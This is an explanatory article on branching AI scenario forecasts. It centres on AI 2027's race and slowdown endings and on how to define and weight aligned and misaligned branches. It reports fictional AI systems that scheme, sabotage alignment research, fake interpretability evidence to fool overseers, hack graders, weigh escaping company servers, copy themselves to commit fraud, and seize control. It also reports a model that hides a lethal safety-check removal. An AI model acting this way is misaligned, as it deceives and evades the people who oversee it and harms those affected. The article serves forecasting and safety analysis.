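# Branching AI Scenario Forecasts: Weighing and Combining Aligned and Misaligned Futures

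## What a branching scenario forecast is

A branching scenario forecast tells one story about the future up to a certain point, then splits into two or more endings. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and soon outdo people at everything else. Late in 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending, in which humans lose control of the technology, and a "slowdown" ending, in which they keep control.

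In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and OpenAI hired him a year later. He left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*, as Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go. A forecast attaches a probability to a claim that events can prove right or wrong, such as a 70% chance of rain in Geneva tomorrow. A scenario need not be a forecast. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a long scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040, and it is offered as what should happen, not as what will. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* released it with two new colleagues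 in July 2026. *AI 2027* acknowledged that it depicted only "one of many possible futures", but its stated goal was "predictive accuracy".

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, even though each step is likely. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so the chance that events follow it closely is tiny. It is more useful to estimate the probability of a branch, which is the set of all possible futures that share a stated feature, such as "humans keep control." The slowdown ending is one example from the very large number of stories in that branch.

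One clear benefit of the detail is that readers can check it later. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong, by the group's own account, but it also anticipated AI models that reason step by step in writing, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT.

Branching scenario forecasts combine two older traditions whose practitioners disagree about whether to assign probabilities. The older tradition is scenario planning. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military took it up in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. They trace today's standard method to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, and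 Pierre Wack, who worked on scenarios at Shell. A team writes a small set of contrasting, plausible futures and tests its strategy against each, usually without saying which is most likely.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of branching AI scenarios using information up to April 2025. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions about the coming years, such as whether AI would speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Some of these stories start the same way and diverge at a single event. The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously and to look at the decisions that lead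 to each one.

Leaving out probabilities can help people keep in mind futures they consider unlikely. Chermack and colleagues describe a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners in the mid-2000s drew up three futures, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and they rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. If asked for a probability, they would presumably have given a small one and moved on. People remembered the stories, and the centre did eventually form partnerships with industry. But a set of futures without weights also lets readers choose the one that suits them. Chermack and colleagues also review a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, which found that loose methods left room for cherry-picking favourable futures.

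Probabilistic forecasters have the opposite complaint, that words such as "plausible" commit nobody to anything. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) recommend contests in which every entrant must state a number. Their example is a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone during 2013. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the questions were about events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers picked ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Questions about superhuman AI often concern a much more distant future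 and have no close precedent, so success in that tournament is only modest evidence that the same methods will work for them.

Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) argue for combining the two traditions. Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman have since worked out a procedure for this in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners write scenarios in the usual way, break each one down into its driving forces and the early signs that would reveal them, and turn those signs into questions with definite answers. Forecasters then put probabilities on the questions, and the planners revise the scenarios accordingly. A branching scenario forecast combines the traditions more directly by keeping the stories and putting a probability on each branch.

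### Aligned and misaligned

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals and behavior its developers intended, and misaligned otherwise. For example, if a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that keeps failing its tests, an aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. Something similar has already happened in training, where *AI 2027* cites OpenAI researchers who found models hacking the grading system to get higher scores. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning.

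Sources use "aligned" and "misaligned" somewhat differently. In *AI 2027*, a document called the "Spec" sets out the developer's intentions, and a misaligned system is one that has not internalised it in the right way, which is nearly the definition above. CFG's test is instead whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. A world without such a method could still contain an aligned system through luck, so a forecaster who switches between the two definitions will put some futures in the wrong branch.

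An aligned system can still do harm, because a system that faithfully serves its developers is as good or bad as what they want from it. One reason to branch a forecast on alignment is that whether AI systems are aligned changes nearly every later prediction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does not expect humans to keep effective control if companies go on racing towards superintelligence. If the companies do somehow align their systems, it expects a tiny group, or even one person, to command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Someone forecasting who will govern in 2045 therefore has to ask whether any human will in the misaligned branch, and which humans will in the aligned one.

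Observers mostly cannot tell by looking at a system whether it is aligned or misaligned, which makes it hard to rule out either branch. Midway through *AI 2027*, the company trains a model called Agent-3 to be honest, and its measured rate of deception falls. The staff cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying, because its behaviour fits both explanations. The episode is fictional, but real systems pose the same problem, since a test that an honest system and a skilled deceiver would both pass barely changes the odds between them. Misalignment that the developer has not recognised, so that the system looks aligned, is called hidden misalignment.

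A model's written reasoning, as well as its behaviour, could be evidence of whether it is aligned. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 the leading models no longer reason in readable text. It says that if the models that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the whole story will be more hopeful.

### The vocabulary of chance

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely something is. We can check a weather forecaster's 70% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about seven in ten of those days. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a single forecast of it this way, and the number expresses how strongly the forecaster believes the claim.

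A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. A commuter's chance of being late may be 5% on an ordinary morning and 90% if the train is cancelled. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that a particular branch is the real one. Forecasters often publish conditional forecasts without calling them that, and readers miss the condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The prediction assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so someone who expects governments to impose one can accept the forecast and still expect a later date.

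A recommendation can contain conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project presents the later effects in the *AI 2040* story as predictions of what would follow if governments adopted the plan, but it does not predict that they will.

Branches are mutually exclusive if no two of them can both happen, and exhaustive if at least one of them must happen. In a football match, a home win and an away win are mutually exclusive but not exhaustive, because the match could end in a draw. When branches are both mutually exclusive and exhaustive, their probabilities, called branch weights, sum to 1.

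Sets of scenarios written for planning often fail the second test, and for good reasons. CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because its team thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy, not because it thought the omitted futures were unlikely. Weights that summed to 1 over the published scenarios would therefore have been wrong. The usual fix is to add a residual branch, which covers every future that the named branches leave out.

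Three further terms, mode, median and mean, describe the middle of a range of possibilities. Suppose someone waits for a bus on five mornings, for 2, 2, 3, 8 and 20 minutes. The mode is the most common value, 2 minutes. The median is the value with as many waits below it as above it, 3 minutes. The mean is the total wait divided by the number of mornings, 35/5, or 7 minutes. The 20-minute wait raises the mean but doesn't affect the mode or median. Forecast dates for a new technology tend to be lopsided in the same way, because the technology can arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today.

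Confusing the mode of a forecast with its median has already caused trouble. In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. The medians, the dates by which AGI was given a 50% chance of having arrived, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 the medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, and several newspapers reported that the forecasts had slipped. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objects that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. The forecasts had moved later, but part of the apparent slip came from comparing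 two different statistics.

### A tree with two branches

A drawing of the simplest branching forecast starts with one dot on the left of a page. The dot marks the branch point, which is the event, decision or unknown fact at which the futures divide. In this example, the unknown fact is whether the first superintelligent system is aligned. To keep the tree small, the example assumes that someone will build such a system.

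Two lines run from the dot, one to "aligned", labeled 0.6, and one to "misaligned", labeled 0.4. These numbers are the branch weights. Like all the numbers in this example, they are illustrative, not estimates.

Two more lines run from "aligned", one to "catastrophe" (0.05) and one to "no catastrophe" (0.95). Two lines also run from "misaligned" to the same outcomes, with 0.5 on each. The numbers on these four lines are the conditional forecasts. Catastrophe here means permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The 0.05 is above zero because people can misuse or fight over a system that does exactly what its developers intended. The 0.5 is below 1 because a misaligned system may be too weak to do lasting damage, or its developers may catch the problem in time.

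The rule is to multiply along each path and then add up the paths that end in the same outcome. It may help to imagine 100 possible futures. In 60 of them the system is aligned, and 5% of those, or 3 futures, end in catastrophe. In the other 40 it is misaligned, and half of those, 20 futures, end in catastrophe. That makes 23 out of 100. In symbols, with C for catastrophe, A for aligned, M for misaligned and a vertical bar for "given that":

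P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(M) × P(C | M)

P(C) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23

The result, 23% in this illustrative case, is the headline probability, which is the overall probability of an outcome across all branches. A third branch would add a third product to the calculation, and the weights would still have to sum to 1.

Statisticians call a weighted average of this kind a mixture. The plain average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%, which would be correct only if the two branches were equally likely. A mixture combines one forecaster's probabilities for different possible worlds, so it differs from pooling, which merges several forecasters' probabilities for the same question into one.

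## What the two endings of AI 2027 actually divide

A good way to find out what a branching forecast divides is to list its main events in order, find the first one at which the endings differ, and label each event as a fact about the AI system, a human decision or an outcome. The labels help because each kind of event calls for different evidence. For example, experiments on a model can help show whether it is aligned, but not how a committee will vote.

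In *AI 2027*, the leading model, Agent-4, is misaligned in both endings. The endings divide over what a committee decides to do about it, whereas the small tree above splits on whether the AI is aligned.

### The story before the split

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of models, each of which helps build the next. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to the company and is honest only about things the training process can check. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is "adversarially misaligned", meaning it understands that its goals differ from the company's and is willing to scheme to achieve them.

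Nobody at OpenBrain intends Agent-4 to have the goals it ends up with. The company trains it mostly to succeed at long and difficult tasks, and only a small part of the training aims at honesty. Outside a fairly narrow area, training can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 ends up with whatever drives earned the highest scores. These drives are roughly to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. They form the first step in the tree, which is a fact about the system. AI 2027 presents them as a best guess, chosen from a longer list of possible goals in a supplement.

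The staff then find three warning signs. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to its workings, which would make sense if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that research. Probes, tools for finding particular thoughts in a model's internal activity, show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when their work involves neither. When the safety team deliberately builds misaligned models as an experiment, the company's methods neither correct the misalignment nor reliably detect it.

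This evidence is inconclusive, because probes often raise false alarms and the experiment shows only that the company would probably miss a scheming model if it had one. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate, because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. China had narrowed the gap in February by stealing Agent-2.

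In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that trusting it further could lead to an AI takeover. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise that would add safety training and monitoring for Agent-4 while barely slowing the project.

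### The vote

The two endings of *AI 2027* begin with opposite votes by the same committee. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The committee has the same evidence about the model both times, and two members changing sides would reverse either result. Public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment lead to the slowdown vote, but the public is just as angry before the race vote.

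The two endings therefore split at a human decision made under uncertainty. Weighting them requires estimating how likely a group of executives and officials would be to slow down, given worrying but ambiguous evidence and a rival two months behind. Someone could be certain that the first very advanced AI will be misaligned and still give most of the weight to either ending. Research on how training shapes a model's goals is mainly relevant to the part of the story that both endings share.

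### What follows each vote

After the race vote, OpenBrain edits Agent-4's instructions and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust with excellent results and faked evidence, including a tool for reading AI thoughts that works in every test but wrongly shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American side refuses because it is winning. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance for humans to keep control in December 2027.

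Ordinary life then gets better for more than two years. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace under which a shared successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves the two misaligned AIs instead. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

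After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The staff also question isolated copies from different weeks, which can't coordinate their lies and contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 has largely worked out how AI models work internally and hid this so it could align the next model to itself. The company then shuts it down. The decision to slow down comes before the conclusive evidence and makes it possible to get that evidence, which nobody ever gets in the race ending.

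The next model, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's, but the staff can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting. Keeping its reasoning readable makes Safer-1 less useful for research. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President uses emergency powers to close rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

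The researchers now build one misaligned model after another, read each model's reasoning to see how its goals differ from the intended ones, and adjust the training. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, they have Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning they can read. One suggested part of the new method is spending something like 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%. Safer-2 helps oversee Safer-3, whose reasoning humans can no longer read directly, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

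Even here, the people in the story don't know that they have succeeded. By April 2028 the researchers can't keep up with their AIs, and they disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned. It passes its tests, but AIs wrote most of them. DeepCent's model also passes its tests that summer, and readers know that it is misaligned and Safer-4 is aligned only because the narrator tells them. DeepCent had suspected a problem but couldn't slow down without falling further behind, so it chose an alignment method that everyone present thought would probably work.

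China's AI is misaligned in both endings of AI 2027, so the slowdown ending contains one aligned superintelligence and one misaligned one. DeepCent's model, the Chinese system, secretly offers to betray China in a deal that gives the aligned Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent's model the rest. Whether AI is aligned in this world therefore depends on which system a forecaster is asking about.

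For a while, life in the two endings looks much the same. A passage about the 2028 economy, in which AIs in government manage job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, appears in both almost word for word, with only the AI's name changed. Someone living through that year would learn little from the growth figures or new medicines about which ending they were in, so the race ending is a long illustration of hidden misalignment.

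The slowdown ending, in which humans keep control, also leaves open whether democracy survives. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls an aligned superintelligence because it must approve any change to the AI's instructions. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but an appendix explains that the arrangement can't last. Sooner or later the committee must either give up its power or use the AI to end democracy, and AI 2027 considers both plausible.

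### The rebuilt tree

The table below sets out the main steps in order.

| Step | Kind | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training makes Agent-4 misaligned | Fact about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Agent-4 leaves ambiguous traces of scheming | Fact about the system | Yes | Yes |
| A whistleblower leaks the memo | Human decision | Yes | Yes |
| The committee votes | Human decision | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
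| Alignment of the next model | Fact about the system | Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | Safer-1 is misaligned but readable |
| Alignment of America's superintelligence | Fact about the system | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Alignment of China's AI | Fact about the system | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Who ends up in control | Outcome | The AIs, which later kill nearly everyone | A small committee, at least at first |

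The two endings of AI 2027 are identical up to the vote. After that, even the facts about the AI systems depend partly on the decision, because the vote determines how much time and computing power go into alignment.

A full tree would have many more paths. The committee could vote to slow down, for example, and the alignment work could still fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a slowdown vote, a 60% chance of then exposing Agent-4 and building a readable successor, and a 40% chance of then finding a training method that works in time. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%. That leaves a 38% chance that the committee slows down but the plan fails at a later step. Neither ending shows such a future, and a reader who treats the vote as a choice between disaster and safety will overlook it.

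The committee could also vote to continue and get lucky, because the warning signs were false alarms and Agent-4 was aligned all along. Many people in the industry expect something like this. A footnote in *AI 2027* reports that most of the employees of leading AI companies whom the authors had talked to didn't think they would need to slow down at all. It adds that most companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, in the belief that their AIs won't be misaligned. People who believe this disagree with the story's first step, where Agent-4 is misaligned, before the vote even takes place.

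### How the authors wrote the endings

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, several times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They then went back to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending, based on what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control.

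The race ending is therefore a guess at what will happen, while the slowdown ending is a guess at how humans would keep control if they managed to. The slowdown ending could be the most realistic available story of success even if success is very unlikely, just as the most likely way for a weak football team to win the league can still be very improbable.

In episode 50 of the AI risk interview podcast AXRP (August 2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained why the team wrote two endings. They wanted to see what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to a wider range of readers.

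Lifland said the team had tried for some time to write a more robust good ending, in which humans would survive even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make it realistic, because a longer slowdown needed the United States, China and the companies to behave in ways the team found very hard to believe. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, Lifland agreed. Filan later described that ending as mostly a forecast about governments combined with some wishful thinking about alignment, and Lifland thought this was a good description. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, does the reverse, combining a forecast about alignment with wishful thinking about governments.

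The authors make a similar admission in an appendix, where they say that the slowdown ending rests on "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describe it as muddling through, with help from luck and from virtuous people winning power struggles. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't recommend the rest of what the characters do.

The method of asking what happens next also has a weakness that affects both endings. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely development will leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, if the months are independent. A story made only of likely steps therefore has too few wild events. Lifland said that the team tried to correct for this and probably didn't go far enough.

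### The missing probabilities

The authors do not appear to have published a probability for either ending. The main text and its notes say the race ending seemed most plausible but give no figure. On AXRP, Filan said he understood that the team thought the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't dispute it, but neither gave a number. "More likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and the difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for each ending.

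The first step in the tree has no published probability either. The team built numerical models of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards, but no comparable model of whether it would be aligned. Lifland said the story has misaligned AI probably because that was "the median view of our team going in", and added that it is hard to change one's view. He described himself as generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. The most consequential assumption in the story therefore rests on the judgement of a few people who mostly shared it before they started.

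Lifland has since tried a very simple model of the chance of alignment. Its inputs are how much computing power goes to alignment, compared with a full-speed effort to make AI more capable, and how well the people in charge make decisions. He doubts that such a model is very useful until someone can estimate well how training and testing change that chance.

In AI 2027, the AI comes to value knowledge, power and other things that are useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled that the team gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The probability that AI is misaligned in some way is much higher, since it includes every other wrong goal.

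The second number concerns the deaths in 2030. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources, and it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. Human extinction is therefore a separate step from losing control, and the authors were much less sure of it. The catastrophe figure in the small tree above counts both outcomes, so this distinction wouldn't change it, but a forecast of extinction would have to multiply by the chance that losing control leads to extinction.

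### Criticism of the two endings

Max Harms argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the race ending is the only realistic one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as his personal view. Harms admires the scenario as a whole and accepts that the slowdown ending wasn't meant to be the likely one, but he thinks it depends on "wildly optimistic miracles" and that readers should treat it as an exercise in hope.

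He objects to several steps. He doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously at the vote. They are used to managing people, so they would ask for better oversight of the AI they had rather than a different kind of mind. He also expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, realized that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from the company's computers as a precaution.

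Harms approves of keeping the AI's reasoning in English, but sees a danger in relying on it, because developers who keep choosing models that seem safe may end up with models that are good at appearing safe, whether or not they are. He also thinks that if one country paused, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, determined developers would take the models to a third country. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

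AI 2027 already concedes much of this by calling its own alignment assumptions optimistic, but its authors disagree with the point about escape. On AXRP, Lifland argued that an escaped AI would have little computing power, because a few companies own most of the chips, and that people would unite against it if they found out. An AI that stays and keeps its employer's trust can gradually gain control of the company and then influence the government. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest when an AI can't align its successor to itself, because it would then lose out even if it stayed.

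Whether the AI would try to escape affects how much a vote to slow down could achieve, because a committee can't shelve a model that has already escaped. Harms and AI 2027 agree that the race ending is more likely, and Harms only guesses that he finds the slowdown ending even less realistic than AI 2027 does. Neither gives numbers, so we can't tell whether they are far apart.

One early reader, who had played in one of the team's research war games, objected to the format. The reader felt that having two scenarios came across as a rhetorical device for telling people to change course or end up in the bad one. The reader believed this was unintentional, but wanted a third scenario about a separate concern, so that people would think through how events might unfold instead of choosing a side.

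Lifland's reasons for having two endings partly answer this complaint, because a single ending would have seemed even more certain. He and his coauthors also say they explored many other branches while writing, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, though Lifland was disappointed with the entries. The complaint is still fair, because the fork comes at a moral choice and leads to one mostly bad ending and one mostly good one. AI 2027 explains in a note that the two endings were arrived at in different ways, but a reader who skips the note could easily take them for two forecasts of the same kind. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and fails or races and turns out to be lucky, would have made the story much harder to read as a lesson.

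Including more companies might also have added branches. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain far ahead of its American rivals because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024. Lifland now expects a closer race, which he thinks would make a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs more likely. In a closer race, one committee's vote would decide less, because it would bind only one of several leading developers.

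Some readers took a lesson from *AI 2027* that its two endings don't support. SE Gyges argues in a response to the scenario that many people took it as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Gyges cites JD Vance, the US vice-president, who told an interviewer that he had read it. Asked about a pause, Vance worried that Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese influence. But China's leaders don't control their own AI in either ending, and in the race ending China asks for a pause and the United States refuses.

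## Defining branches for aligned and misaligned outcomes

Before putting weights on aligned and misaligned branches, a forecaster has to decide which AI system the labels describe, at what date, whether they depend on its goals or its conduct, and how to treat a system that is only partly aligned. Otherwise, two people can agree on every event in a scenario and still disagree about whether AI was aligned in it. One may have the leading American system in mind and the other its Chinese rival, or they may be thinking of different years, such as 2027 and 2035.

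### Which system, and when

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a variation on AI 2027 in which the same branch could be labelled aligned or misaligned, depending on which AI system is used to define it. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. By November 2027, the scenario has one aligned system, a rival company's Elara-3, and two misaligned ones, OpenBrain's Agent-4 and China's Deep-2.

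A forecaster could ask whether every leading system is aligned, whether at least one is, or whether the most capable one is, and the probabilities can differ widely. Suppose there are three leading systems, each with a 60% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The chance that all three are aligned is 0.6³, or about 22%, while the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice, developers use similar methods, so the systems' outcomes are correlated, which would pull both figures towards 60%.

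Classifying each world by whether its most capable system is aligned gives it a single label at any given moment, but the label can change. In Veld's story, Agent-4 is ahead in September, a Chinese system leads by early November, and the United States narrowly regains the lead in December with Elara-3. The label changes from misaligned to aligned in about three months, although the goals of the three systems have not changed.

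The date can be a day on the calendar or an event. A calendar date is easy to check, but different worlds may be at different stages when it arrives. At the end of 2030, one world might have superintelligence and another only better office software. Using an event lets us compare every world at the same stage, but the event may never happen.

The moment when AI can automate AI research is a good point at which to define the branches, because from then on the AI does much of the work of building and aligning its successors. A misaligned system could use that work to pass on its own goals. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote in May that he had come to believe this automation was under way, and that it would be followed by a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". The same month, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that the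 leading companies were close to automating their research but still had humans in the loop.

The event should be the first use inside a company, because a public release may come much later. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, includes one in which the public only gets systems about six months behind the best.

### Goals, conduct and partial alignment

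Conduct is easier to observe than goals, but an honest system and a patient deceiver can behave the same way. *Take-off*, one of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, shows this. In 2027 a company's models are helpful and harmless across thousands of tasks, and a few researchers grow uneasy because the models seem too perfect. In one of the story's two endings, the AIs go on looking after people fairly well. In the other, most of them turn out to have been waiting until they controlled enough of the economy and the armed forces, and anyone judging by conduct would have called them aligned until 2032.

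A forecast of catastrophe therefore has to be about goals, meaning how the system would act if it had the chance, including when it believed nobody was watching. Goals in this sense shouldn't be limited to grand ambitions. In Veld's story, a hospital network asks a model called Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. Because its training rewarded speed, Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. It had identified the danger and didn't tell the engineers, but it had no plan to seize power.

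Nova, a personal assistant in another Centre for Future Generations scenario, is a similar case. A user keeps telling it to make quick money from cryptocurrency, so it copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft. Nova is pursuing a goal that a human gave it, so a definition of misalignment that requires a desire for power might exclude both Nova and Neuro-2.

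No system is likely to be perfectly aligned. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), three of the people who wrote AI 2027 and two of their best-known critics all expect AIs on the current path to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. If every flaw counted as misalignment, the aligned branch would be almost empty, and putting a system in the misaligned branch would reveal little about how dangerous it was.

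One workable test is whether the developers can still correct the system. By this test, a system is misaligned if it would knowingly deceive its developers about something serious, sabotage their work or resist correction. Neuro-2 and Nova are therefore misaligned, while a model that flatters its users is aligned. The AIs in the better ending of *Take-off* are harder to classify. Many of them have developed a love of mathematics and sometimes use resources for it that people want for something else, and it isn't clear whether they would stop if told to. Forecasters could add a third branch for partly aligned systems, but they would then have to draw two disputed boundaries instead of one and give the new branch its own weight and forecasts.

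### A four-branch example

For example, a forecast that combines these choices could set the branch point at the first internal deployment, by any developer, of an AI able to automate AI research, meaning that the developer's research would continue at full speed without its human researchers. The labels would describe the most capable such system at that moment.

| Branch | What happens |
|---|---|
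| A (aligned) | A developer deploys such a system by the end of 2035, and it is aligned |
| D (detected) | The system is misaligned, and people recognise this before the developer gives it wide autonomy |
| H (hidden) | The system is misaligned, and nobody recognises this in time |
| O (other) | No developer deploys such a system by the end of 2035 |

A system has "wide autonomy" once its developer lets it design and train its successor without people checking each step. People "recognise" misalignment when the developer, or a government overseeing it, officially concludes that the system is more likely misaligned than not. A memo from the safety team raising concerns isn't enough. Under these definitions, the race ending of AI 2027 belongs in H and the slowdown ending belongs in D.

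The labels don't change afterwards. If an aligned system builds a misaligned successor, the future stays in A, and the forecaster accounts for that danger in the conditional forecast. If a company recognises the problem but presses on, the future stays in D, because D depends only on what people know.

The chance of catastrophe is likely to differ greatly between D and H, which is a reason not to merge them into one misaligned branch. In D, somebody can at least decide to stop. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% in D and 80% in H, and that D and H are equally likely. A merged branch would then have a 50% chance of catastrophe. If better detection tools made D four times as likely as H, the merged figure would fall to 32% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%), although neither D nor H had become safer. A forecaster who had merged them would have trouble seeing why the figure had changed.

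Merging D and H into one misaligned branch also makes it easy to mistake a clean test result for strong evidence against misalignment in general. If a company tests its system thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, D becomes much less likely, but a clean result is expected under both A and H.

O is the residual branch. Without it, the weights of A, D and H would have to sum to 1, which makes sense only for someone certain that such a system will arrive by the end of 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two critics in the joint essay, are far from certain. They argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. They wrote that researchers were nowhere near AI that improves itself in a 2025 guide to their view, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In reply to their original essay, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted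 that AI would begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The two sides therefore disagree sharply about the weight of O, and the reports from May 2026 support a smaller weight than Narayanan and Kapoor's remark implies.

Their view doesn't lie entirely in O, however, because they don't claim that AI's abilities will stop growing. They mainly argue that laws, habits and slow-moving institutions limit AI's effect on society, and they think these limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. A world with automated research and slow social change would belong in A, D or H. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes such a world, in which automation dramatically speeds up AI development and most of the public hardly notices at first.

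Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Someone who shares their view would therefore give O a large weight and expect few catastrophes in D and H. AI 2027 accepts that such controls can work on weaker systems but predicts that they will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

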